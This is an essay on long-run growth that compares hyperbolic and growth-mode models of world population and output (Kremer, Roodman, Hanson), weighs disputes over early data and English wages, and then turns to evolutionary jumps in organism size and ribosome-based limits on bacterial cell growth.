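For three decades the forecast was too low. Population growth stopped accelerating after the 1960s, but the population was already far enough above the curve to stay there until the 1990s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the curve overtook the population in about 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has the population still above the curve in 1994. By the start of 2026 the curve gave about 200 billion people, roughly 25 times the actual number.

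IBTimes UK also reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about the cut von Foerster and his colleagues called for. The drop happened without the worldwide control mechanism they had in mind, although some governments, notably China's, did limit births.

### Kremer's model

Von Foerster's group offered little more than a hint of why a larger population should grow faster. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism. He starts with output:

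Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, p is population and T is the amount of land. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the last. If α is 2/3, doubling the population with the same technology cuts income per person by about a fifth.

The next assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that when income per person is above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back to that level. Better technology therefore leads to a larger population but no lasting rise in income per person. With α at 2/3, doubling the level of technology, A, eventually raises the population eightfold.

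The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. Since everyone can use an invention, the growth rate of technology is g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the three steps gives

growth rate of population = g·p/(1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, as in von Foerster's curve. The relevant population is everyone who can eventually learn of an invention, not just the people of one country. In Kremer's example, Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented by at least as many people.

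The acceleration can survive if ideas get harder to find. Using λ and φ as in Jones's equation, Kremer shows that the population's growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power

λ − (1−φ) × land's share of income

Suppose λ = 1 and each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, as in Philippon's linear model, so φ = 0. If land's share is a third, the power is 2/3, and growth still accelerates. But with Bloom and colleagues' modern estimate for the United States, 1−φ = 3, the power would be zero, and the population would grow at a constant rate. With the same estimate but land's share at a tenth, the power would be 0.7. Whether the same process could have driven both ancient and modern growth therefore depends heavily on how much land mattered and whether ideas used to be easier to find.

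### How well population predicts its own growth

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BCE. The annual population growth rate was 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.03. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, and the calendar year explained almost none. He also estimated the power to which population is raised, in a version that gave longer periods more weight, and got 1.03, close to the 1 his simple model predicts.

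The 92% comes mostly from recent centuries, when growth rates were high. The table compares some of his data with a rule of 0.52 points per billion.

| Start of period | Population | Actual yearly growth | Growth by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 million | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
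| 1800 | 900 million | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |

After 5000 BCE the population grew about 13 times as fast as the rule implies. This hardly affects the regression, because the gap is only 0.03 percentage points, which is tiny compared with modern growth rates. Kremer defends measuring errors in percentage points on the grounds that early growth was close to zero on any estimate. But growth at 13 times the predicted rate during the spread of farming is a large departure from the smooth trend. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, needs separate hyperbolas for the periods before 500 BCE and after 500 CE, though he finds no takeoff in population at the industrial revolution.

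### Regions separated by rising seas

A regression on one world history can't show that population caused technology to advance, so Kremer looked for several histories to compare. When the ice melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island from one another. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster. The table shows how they compared in 1500, when contact had just resumed. The model's figures assume a starting density of 0.031 people per square kilometre everywhere, and Kremer set the model's one free parameter to match the Old World.

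| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and farming, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

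Those odds make the evidence look stronger than it is. Larger landmasses have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. It matches the Old World only if population speeds up growth more than six times as strongly as in Kremer's regressions. Archaeologists dispute whether Tasmania lost tools because its population was small.

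Even if larger populations did advance faster, growth could still have come in steps. The Old World and the Americas had farming, but mainland Australia and Tasmania didn't. Kremer attributes this to larger populations being more likely to invent farming. Someone who believes in necessary transitions could accept this and add that population density stayed low in Australia because better hunting tools, however many, could not raise it as farming did. The evidence from these four regions is therefore consistent with both smooth acceleration and growth in steps.

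### Growth with random shocks

If growth does feed on itself, an accident in one century can change every later century. Earlier researchers fitted a fixed curve and treated departures from it as noise. Roodman instead built the accidents into the growth process. In his model, world output Y changes over a very short time dt by

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is the hyperbolic growth described at the start. The second, with δ below zero, is steady decay, such as the loss of knowledge and equipment. The third adds random shocks of typical size σ, where dW is a tiny random step up or down. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and output would then grow from a lower level. The model describes a range of possible histories, and actual history is one draw from that range.

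Roodman multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. For income, he used Angus Maddison's figures from the year 1 onwards and assumed bare subsistence in 10,000 BCE. He filled the gaps between income estimates before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. This rough method makes income fall after the Black Death, for example, when average income in Europe probably rose.

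His preferred fit uses 36 data points since 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950. The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories the model generates, so the actual path looks typical. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

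Raising or lowering the estimates of ancient output by a factor of up to 2.7 moves the median only to 2043 or 2050. Data going back to one million BCE give 2041 or 2060, depending on whether Roodman uses one figure per decade or one per year after 1950. But one of these longer fits implies that early humans had a 98% chance of never achieving sustained growth. Roodman suggests that either humanity was very lucky or the model leaves out too much.

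### Why 2047 is not a forecast of infinity

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. He names three things the model leaves out that become important as growth speeds up. New techniques and equipment take time to spread, which matters little when growth is 1% a year but a great deal when it is 1% an hour. People would also change how much they save and invest as their circumstances changed, but the model holds these choices nearly fixed. Finally, the economy runs on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

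He showed how a limit could matter by simulating an economy whose natural resources regrow by 0.1% a year while production uses them up. Output accelerates as before, but the resources run out near the expected explosion and output falls to zero. He concludes that the same feedback could lead to much greater output or to a crash, and that economists who study only steady growth may overlook both.

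The model also fits the last two centuries poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 climbs steadily towards the top of the predicted range, and after 1960 it drifts towards the bottom. The pattern is even clearer when Roodman predicts each observation using only earlier data. This suggests that the industrial revolution was not entirely a random fluctuation around a smooth trend. The model fits even worse when applied to income per person alone. Income per person rose so suddenly that, in the median simulated history, it becomes infinite before 6600 BCE.

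The low observations since 1960 cast the most doubt on the date. The model predicts future growth from the level of output, not from its recent growth rate. With B at 0.55 and 28 years left before the singularity, output in 2019 should have been growing by roughly 6.5% a year, but it had grown by about 3.7% a year since 2000. Starting the hyperbolic equation from that lower rate moves the singularity to about 2070.

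### Richer people had fewer children

Population growth stopped accelerating because the second step of Kremer's model, in which higher income leads to more people, no longer held. Kremer expected this, and he shows in a fuller version of the model how the loop can cause its own end.

His simple version assumes that population adjusts to new technology at once, but people can have only so many children. If land's share of income is a third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person from rising. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, which could offset technological growth of only about 0.7% a year. As the number of inventors rises, technology eventually improves faster than population growth can offset, and people start getting richer.

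Above a certain income, people have fewer children. As wages rise, especially women's, parents give up more income to spend time raising a child. They also have more reason to pay for a long education for a few children instead of raising many. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. The fall departed so far from the earlier trend that his model, fitted to population alone, puts the median date for the explosion at 2175.

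After this point, Kremer's model behaves much like Jones's theory, and income per person can grow steadily as long as the population does. One model therefore covers thousands of years of accelerating growth with little gain in income, then a period of rising income, then steady growth, without any outside event to start or stop these phases.

The fall in births fits the timing of the slowdown in population growth better than that of the slowdown in output. Fewer births in 1970 would not have reduced the number of new researchers until the 1990s, yet world output was already falling behind Roodman's curve in the 1960s and 1970s. By Jones's figures, the number of researchers in rich countries also kept growing much faster than the population. Fewer births therefore can't explain all of the shortfall, and something else must also have slowed growth, perhaps that ideas became harder to find.

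Roodman thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries needs explaining more than the earlier acceleration does, and may be a temporary departure from it. He points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same rate. Jones argues that a rising share of people in research and more education made up for the slower population growth.

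### An end without a collapse

The population curve came within a few decades of its singularity, but neither a collapse nor a reset followed. Johansen and Sornette were right that a singularity signals a change of regime, but this change took decades and led to slower growth. Hundreds of millions of families separately decided to put less of their surplus into population growth, which is roughly how West's equation allows a population to avoid the singularity.

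The fall in birth rates could be called a transition because it changed how the population grows. But it did not renew growth, so it doesn't support the idea that growth needs transitions to continue. It does show that a system can leave a hyperbolic path without a breakthrough. Sixty years of data is not enough to determine whether living standards can keep rising for centuries afterwards.

Kremer's model also can't show whether growth needed farming, because it represents all technology as a single number, A. One large invention counts the same as many small ones that add up to it, so the model assumes that small improvements could have replaced farming. Testing that assumption would require a society that reached the population density of farmers by improving its hunting and gathering, and none of Kremer's regions did.

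For growth to return to the old curve, higher output would again have to lead to more researchers. Since the 1960s, higher incomes have been accompanied by fewer births. Projecting a date such as 2047 means assuming that higher output still leads to more researchers, or that something replaces that link. If output rises far above its present path, Roodman considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause.

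## The view that history is a few growth modes, and whether the data show it

Hanson treats farming and industry as the only two events since the first humans that fundamentally changed the growth rate, while Kremer and Roodman treat them as bumps on a single accelerating curve. On Hanson's account, each growth mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Testing his view depends on how much anyone really knows about growth before about 1500.

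### Three modes in two million years

Hanson uses 54 estimates of world output from two million BCE to the end of the twentieth century, measured as the number of people that output could support at subsistence. He fits them in two ways. One simply adds up several exponential terms. A fast-growing term eventually dominates such a sum, however small it was at the start. The version he prefers combines an older mode x and a newer mode y as

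(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. The power a sets how sharp the change is. If the newer mode, y, is half as large as the older mode, x, it has 16% of the weight when a = 2.4, his estimate for the arrival of farming, but 48% when a = 0.094, his estimate for the arrival of industry. He takes these estimates to mean that farming largely replaced hunting, because the two competed for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

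| Mode | Becomes the largest term | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 150 times | 480-fold |
| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years | 250 times | 190-fold |
| Industry | 2020 CE | 6.3 years | 140 times | at least 590-fold |

Hanson measures the speed-up for hunting against the growth of animal brains, which he treats as an earlier growth mode, although he admits that brain size does not translate directly into output. The largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years.

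A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never come near. The model can include such a high rate because its industrial transition is so slow. In its equation, the weight of the industrial mode takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, from roughly 1800 to 2230, so growth should still be speeding up. The equation implies that world output grew 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's figures it only doubled.

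The simple sum fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it needs a fourth mode. This mode doubles every 58 years and takes over around 1730, before one that doubles every 15 years takes over in 1903. Hanson can't find a natural interpretation for the 58-year mode. It seems to be needed only because a simple sum can't produce a slow enough change from farming to industry.

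Hanson does suggest how a new growth mode begins. Parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but they nearly always slow down when they run into the limits of the rest of the economy. Very rarely, one of them reorganises the economy around itself and keeps growing at the same pace. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took about a century to double then, but now doubles in close to 15 years, so the modern growth mode may have something to do with how specialists create and spread knowledge. Hanson calls this evidence weak, and it is, because among many fast-growing activities some are bound to match the economy's later growth rate.

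### The forecast of doublings in weeks

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming it will speed growth up by about as much as the earlier ones did. Dividing the latest mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, the economy would grow 67-million-fold in a year. In his illustration, such a mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

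The date of the next transition is harder to estimate. If industry raised output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1996 or 1976. So Hanson also counts doublings only from when a mode becomes the largest, which gives 2067 or 2075. He tested the method by fitting both models to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial takeover around 2060.

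Hanson's forecast has changed with the details of the model. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short announcement of the first version, gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. The abstract of the final version gives "days, not years", and in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he has the economy doubling every month or faster. Much of the spread comes from the unexplained 58-year mode. If it counts as a real mode, some past speed-ups were much smaller, and the simple sum allows a next doubling time as long as four years.

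The small sample is a more serious problem. Apart from animal brains, there are only two speed-ups and two completed modes in history, and the hunting mode is based on two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE. If the same growth had begun 200,000 years ago instead of two million, the doubling time for hunting would have been 22,000 years, farming would have grown only 25 times as fast, and another 25-fold speed-up today would give a doubling time of three months. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess but sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern.

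A rough calculation shows how little two cases reveal about timing. Suppose each doubling of output carries the same unknown chance of ending the current mode. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. Industry had lasted about 9.2 by 2000, and output has doubled once more since then. With no prior view about the size of the chance, Bayes' rule gives

probability that industry lasts at least x more doublings = (26.7 / (26.7 + x))²

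where 26.7 is the number of doublings so far. The probability of a new mode within two doublings, or about 40 years at the recent pace, is 13%. Within five doublings it is 29%, and the median wait is 11 doublings, or about two centuries. Other evidence could shorten this. To raise the 13% to 50%, what people observe today would have to be about six times as likely if a new mode were that close as if it were not.

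This result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant chance. If modes instead have a typical length of eight or nine doublings, as in Hanson's first method, the next mode is overdue. Two completed modes are too few to show which assumption is right.

### A chain of modes

Roodman points out that an endless series of such modes would end in a singularity, and on Hanson's figures it would come quickly. A mode in which the economy doubled every two weeks would last 20 weeks if it ran for ten doublings. Another 150-fold speed-up would then cut the doubling time to about two hours. That mode would last about a day, and in the next the economy would double in under a minute.

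In Hanson's model, output doubled 8.9 times from hunting to farming and the growth rate doubled 7.9 times, which corresponds to a B of about 0.9 in the hyperbolic equation. From farming to industry, B is about 0.95. The average acceleration is thus close to that in Kremer's model, where B is 1, and greater than in Roodman's, where it is 0.55. The models differ in whether growth also sped up between the transitions.

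Hanson doesn't expect an endless series of growth modes. Even if the economy doubled only every two years in the next mode, and the mode lasted 20 doublings, more than any earlier mode, it would be over in 40 years. He thinks the economy would reach physical limits within a few decades of that.

Roodman objects more to the lack of a theory. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that every growth mode was already present and growing two million years ago. The industrial term doubles every 15 years, so in the year 1 it would have been about 10^38 times smaller than in 1903, far less than the output of one person. The equation describes when the modes arrived, but it doesn't include any economic conditions that would cause one to begin. Hanson suggests that a mode becomes possible only above a certain size of economy, which would supply a cause, but he doesn't build this into the equation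 he fits.

### How good the early figures are

The strongest challenge to both sides is that the data are poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found most of the evidence on growth before the industrial revolution extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series takes its population figures since 10,000 BCE from the same source as Kremer's, so the two aren't independent evidence.

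Genetic studies are no substitute for data on the actual population, because they estimate the effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding people that would account for the genetic diversity seen today. A commenter on Garfinkel's post explains that this number can fall while the actual population grows, for example when a farming people wipes out and replaces its neighbours. Garfinkel accepted the correction. The same problem probably affects Hanson's estimate of ten thousand people two million years ago, which comes from genetic evidence.

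Archaeologists also estimate past population by radiocarbon-dating charcoal, bones and other remains, counting how many come from each period, and correcting for the greater loss of older material. Garfinkel reports that most of the resulting graphs show a short, steep rise, which the archaeologists often link to the start of intensive farming in the region. In many, population then stays flat or declines. This pattern looks much more like steps than smooth acceleration.

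Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied below Garfinkel's post, doubts that the method can support this conclusion. When people change how they live, they leave different remains, so a rise in charcoal and bones might reflect new habits. The rises also come at different dates in different regions. Neither man could say whether researchers define "intensive farming" independently of the curve or date its beginning to wherever the curve turns upwards. Garfinkel estimated about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for the question.

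He also ran a version of Kremer's test on the older population figures, estimating how strongly the growth rate rises with population (the B of the hyperbolic equation). Using data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, he got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth, but excludes Kremer's value of 1. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was clearly above zero, but only because of a single data point covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

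Roodman pointed out that rejecting a B of 1 doesn't rule out a singularity, because any value above zero leads to one. Garfinkel agreed. A value of 0.3 lies well within his range, so his test didn't find acceleration but didn't rule it out either. His stronger objection is to tests that include the modern period, because a world with no growth before 1700 and 2% a year afterwards would also give a positive B. Kremer's regression over the whole of history therefore can't distinguish smooth acceleration from a single jump in the growth rate.

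Christiano shows that the case for accelerating growth between farming and industry depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have produced a 13,000-fold rise. Nobody believes it rose that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the usual estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise over the earlier period, which is not absurdly far from the 42-fold rise in Kremer's figures. Christiano concedes that an error of this size is quite possible, and that it would largely remove the case for acceleration.

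### Steps or a noisy curve

If the early data show so little, the choice between the models depends on which seems more plausible beforehand and on data from the last five centuries. Christiano argues that both favour a smooth curve with random shocks. A model with three exponentials has more adjustable numbers, which improve its fit even if the model is wrong. Hanson's preferred version has eight (a starting size and a growth rate for each mode, and two powers for the transitions), while Roodman's model has four. Hanson's average error is far smaller than the 10% he finds for a simple hyperbola, but his model's errors come in runs of 500 to 1,500 years, so his 54 data points are equivalent to many fewer independent ones.

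Christiano also says that three plain exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly, because growth sped up gradually over several centuries. Hanson's power of 0.094 fixes this by making the transition gradual, but a transition that takes 430 years is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration. Garfinkel replies that he wouldn't expect a neat curve during a change that spread unevenly around the world, and that population estimates for most countries between 1500 and 1800 are still guesses.

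Random shocks can also produce what look like steps. Christiano found that two spliced exponentials often fit single runs of various random growth models well, even though the underlying process was continuous. The industrial revolution is slightly harder to explain this way. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. He concludes that growth may be better seen as episodic, although this result is fairly mild evidence.

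Part of the disagreement is about how much weight to give different centuries. Christiano thinks accelerations tend to come after a certain number of doublings of output. On that view, most of the evidence comes from recent history, because roughly ten of the fifteen doublings since 10,000 BCE came after the year 1. Garfinkel's unweighted regressions fit better with the view that accelerations are equally likely in any century, which gives much more weight to the long period before 1500 without clear acceleration.

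The fairest test would be to fit both kinds of model to data up to a given year, record their forecasts for the next century, and repeat this with many different cutoff years. Hanson's test from 1900 is a single trial of this kind, and his preferred model did badly.

### Why Britain and not China

Economic historians mostly see the industrial revolution as a break. Garfinkel calls this the phase transition view, by analogy with abrupt changes such as water freezing. In an addendum to his post, he gives several reasons for leaning towards it.

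Britain produced a very large share of the Industrial Revolution's key inventions, even though China had about 30 times its population and similarly advanced technology. If growth depends mainly on the number of potential inventors, Britain is an odd place for the revolution to start. Growth also varies widely between countries today for reasons other than size. South Korea's growth rate may have been ten times North Korea's for much of their history. Before 1800, similar barriers could have held back every country at once.

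The sources of growth also seem to have changed. Garfinkel, based on his reading on China, attributes much of the country's growth between 200 and 1800 to new crops, newly cleared land and larger markets, and a small part to better machines. Almost all energy then came from plants, which people and animals ate or people burned as fuel, so the supply of land limited the supply of energy until coal removed that limit.

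He illustrates the change with the work of the economic historian Robert Allen. Expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and England had unusually cheap coal, so machines that burned coal and saved labour were profitable there when they wouldn't have been elsewhere. The machines then made further research worthwhile. In this account, growth passes a tipping point and then sustains itself.

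Christiano answers that a few centuries is very little time on the scale of these models. He guesses that in Roodman's model, the date of the takeoff as seen from the year 1000 is uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years, so it hardly matters that Britain took off before China. China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, which suggests that its growth was speeding up too. Christiano also argues that Garfinkel's list of differences counts against Garfinkel's own view. If many separate things limited growth, they should have changed at different times and produced a gradual acceleration, unless something made them change together.

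Garfinkel has the better evidence on China. The population boom owed a lot to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grow on poor land. According to estimates Garfinkel cites, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. The boom also shows a weakness in any test that measures technology by population, because a single exchange of crops between continents can look like a burst of invention.

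Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion below Garfinkel's post, adds that total output can hide both sudden jumps and steady growth in individual sectors. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have shown in the total, because nearly everyone worked in farming. If manufacturing made up 5% of the economy, doubling its output would have raised the total by only 5%. If manufacturing instead grows at a steady 3% a year and farming at 0.1%, total growth starts at about 0.25% and approaches 3% as manufacturing becomes most of the economy, even though neither sector's growth has sped up.

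### English wages since 1250

England has much better records than the world as a whole. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate its productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, which are among the best-measured figures for so long a period. In their simplest model the real wage is

W = (1−α)·A·(Z/L)^α

Here A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how much land matters. As in Kremer's model, each worker produces more when fewer workers share the same land. If α were 0.5, halving the population would raise wages by 41%.

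The Black Death and later plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose a great deal. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages would have been higher for the same population. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, which they could do only if productivity was growing.

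In the full model, which adds capital, estimated productivity does not grow between 1250 and 1590. It then grows by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth appears to have risen in two steps, the first long before steam power mattered. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking for the causes of that first step in changes such as the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the growth of international trade.

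The dates and sizes of the steps still depend on method. The first version of the study, in the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), put growth at 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Another version of *When Did Growth Begin?* put it at 3% until 1760 and 6% from 1770. An older series by Gregory Clark, based on wages, rents and other payments, shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Given this much disagreement about England, economists have little hope of dating a change in growth in 5000 BCE.

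The later step is more doubtful. As steam spread, producing energy no longer required much land, so α fell. Bouscasse and colleagues allow for this and attribute much of the faster growth in output to it. If they hold α fixed, they find a much larger jump in productivity in 1810. On their reading, the industrial revolution owed less to a burst of invention than to production depending less on land. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.1, doubling the population cuts wages by 7% instead of 29%, so the economy can expand much further without making people poorer.

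The results don't rule out a smooth curve either. The very slow growth implied by Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 is within the study's margin of error. At 0.2% a decade, for example, productivity would have risen by 7% between 1250 and 1590, which would be hard to detect in medieval wage data.

English population also responded slowly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling incomes raised population growth by only three to six percentage points a decade, and that the population took more than a century to recover half of a loss from plague. If population responded as slowly in other early societies, even a sudden improvement in technology would appear in population figures as a gentle rise over several centuries.

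### If the steps were real

Hanson's theory gives transitions a larger role in history than any other theory does, but even perfect records that confirmed it in every detail wouldn't show that growth needed them. The older modes never stop in his equation, although transitions make growth faster. Without industry, farming would have gone on doubling output every 909 years, with no ceiling.

Evidence that long-run growth depends on transitions would have to show a mode levelling off before the next one began. Garfinkel mentions a common account of history in which growth fades within each era until a breakthrough revives it. The flat stretches in the radiocarbon graphs and England's three centuries without productivity growth fit this account. So does China under the Song dynasty, where the population doubled between 1000 and 1200, by one set of estimates, in a boom that didn't last.

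These are probably the best historical evidence that growth needs transitions, but each has other possible explanations. Disease, climate or bad government can stop growth, as exhausted technology can, and England's stagnation coincided with repeated plagues. England's revival around 1600 had no single obvious cause. Printing, literacy and trade all spread over generations, so the revival may have come from many modest changes rather than a major transition. Howes adds that every improvement eventually stops raising growth, as tractors do once every farm has one, so continued growth needs new improvements, but they needn't be large.

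The dispute matters less for whether another transition is possible. Garfinkel thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump, at any future date, above 50%. Based on the smooth curve, Christiano's answer to whether growth will accelerate soon is "maybe, maybe not", which he considers an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble the last few decades. Hanson expects a new mode to appear first as a small part of the economy growing at close to the new rate. Most small, fast-growing sectors slow down once they are large, so a new mode would be hard to recognise until it had begun to affect growth in the whole economy.

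## Whether living things needed transitions to grow larger and more complex

World economic history is a single case with only a few growth modes. The history of life is longer and allows better comparisons, because many lineages that never went through the later transitions still have living descendants. If life needed transitions to continue, those lineages should have died out. If life needed transitions only to grow larger and more complex, those lineages should have stayed small and simple.

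### Units that join into larger units

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major evolutionary transitions. *Early evolution without a tree of life* summarises them as replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and proteins, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, colonies and human societies. Their main criterion was a change in how living things store and pass on information, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They added that units which once reproduced separately could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. For example, a skin cell has ancestors that lived alone, but it can't leave the body and start its own lineage.

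Critics objected that the eight transitions had too little in common. People in a society still have children of their own, so human societies don't fit the second criterion. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* reports that Szathmáry's 2015 revision has seven transitions but still ends with human societies with language. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* gives a narrower definition, which covers only cases in which independent individuals form a new, larger individual. The standard examples are the complex cell, the multicellular body and colonies such as those of ants.

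This definition is stricter than any criterion used for the milestone lists, but it doesn't include growth. Fossils give some evidence of whether these transitions also made organisms larger.

### Two jumps in maximum size

Payne, Boyer and colleagues (2008), in *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years*, traced the largest organisms through the fossil record and found that maximum volume rose by about 16 orders of magnitude. BioNumbers' *Dates of pronounced jump (~6 orders of magnitude) in maximum size*, a database entry on the study, lists two jumps of about a millionfold each, around 1.9 billion years ago and between 600 and 450 million years ago. Together they make up about three-quarters of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If maximum size had grown at a constant exponential rate throughout, it would have risen only about fivefold during the 150 million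 years of the second jump.

NESCent, the research centre whose working group produced the study, links the first jump to eukaryotic cells and the second to multicellular organisms. Eukaryotic cells have a nucleus and other internal compartments, and they make up all animals, plants and fungi. Growth since the second jump has been modest. A University of Waikato blog post quotes the study's finding that the largest animals have grown by only 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 30-fold, since the Ordovician period, which ended about 445 million years ago. This looks like a series of S-shaped curves, with each kind of organism levelling off near its own maximum size.

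Some increase would have happened without any transition. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* explains the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that life began in its simplest possible form, so random change could spread only towards greater complexity. The same reasoning applies to size. If lineages start at the minimum size and are equally likely to double or halve at each step, except that they can't shrink below the minimum, about one in twenty would be almost a million times its starting size after 100 steps. But this spread is gradual, so it doesn't explain two sudden jumps. Gaps in the fossil record might explain them, since soft bodies rarely leave fossils.

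Oxygen is another possible cause. Payne and colleagues found that both jumps came with, or slightly after, rises in atmospheric oxygen, which suggests that organisms already had the potential to grow larger and did so once the environment allowed it. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that eukaryotic cells emerged between 2.9 and 2.3 billion years ago, at least 400 million years before the first jump. If those dates are right, the new kind of cell may have been necessary for larger size but wasn't enough on its own, which fits the oxygen explanation.

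More oxygen doesn't always favour larger bodies. In *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, researchers bred simple multicellular organisms for about 800 generations. Larger bodies evolved readily when the organisms could not use oxygen or had plenty of it, but not at levels in between. There were only two jumps, and each came close to both a new kind of organism and a rise in oxygen, so fossils can't separate the two causes. A more informative question is whether the older kind of cell could have grown much larger.

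### How large a bacterium can get

Christopher Kempes and colleagues calculated a limit that comes from ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. Before a cell divides, its ribosomes must make a second copy of all its proteins, including those in the ribosomes themselves. If no proteins break down, the number of ribosomes it needs is at least

N_r = l_p·N_p / (r/μ − l_r)

Here N_p is the number of other proteins, l_p is their average length, l_r is the total length of the proteins in one ribosome, r is the speed at which a ribosome works, and μ is the cell's growth rate. *How hard is it to encapsulate life?* gives the full version, which also accounts for replacing proteins that break down.

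As growth gets faster, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the number of ribosomes rises without limit. The example in the table uses 7,500 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, per ribosome, a figure from *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*. It also assumes that ribosomes add 15 amino acids a second and that other proteins are 300 amino acids long.

| Time for the cell to double | Ribosomes needed per million other proteins |
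|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 4,300 |
| 20 minutes | 16,000 |
| 10 minutes | 55,000 |
| 7 minutes | 190,000 |
| 5.8 minutes or less | no number is enough |

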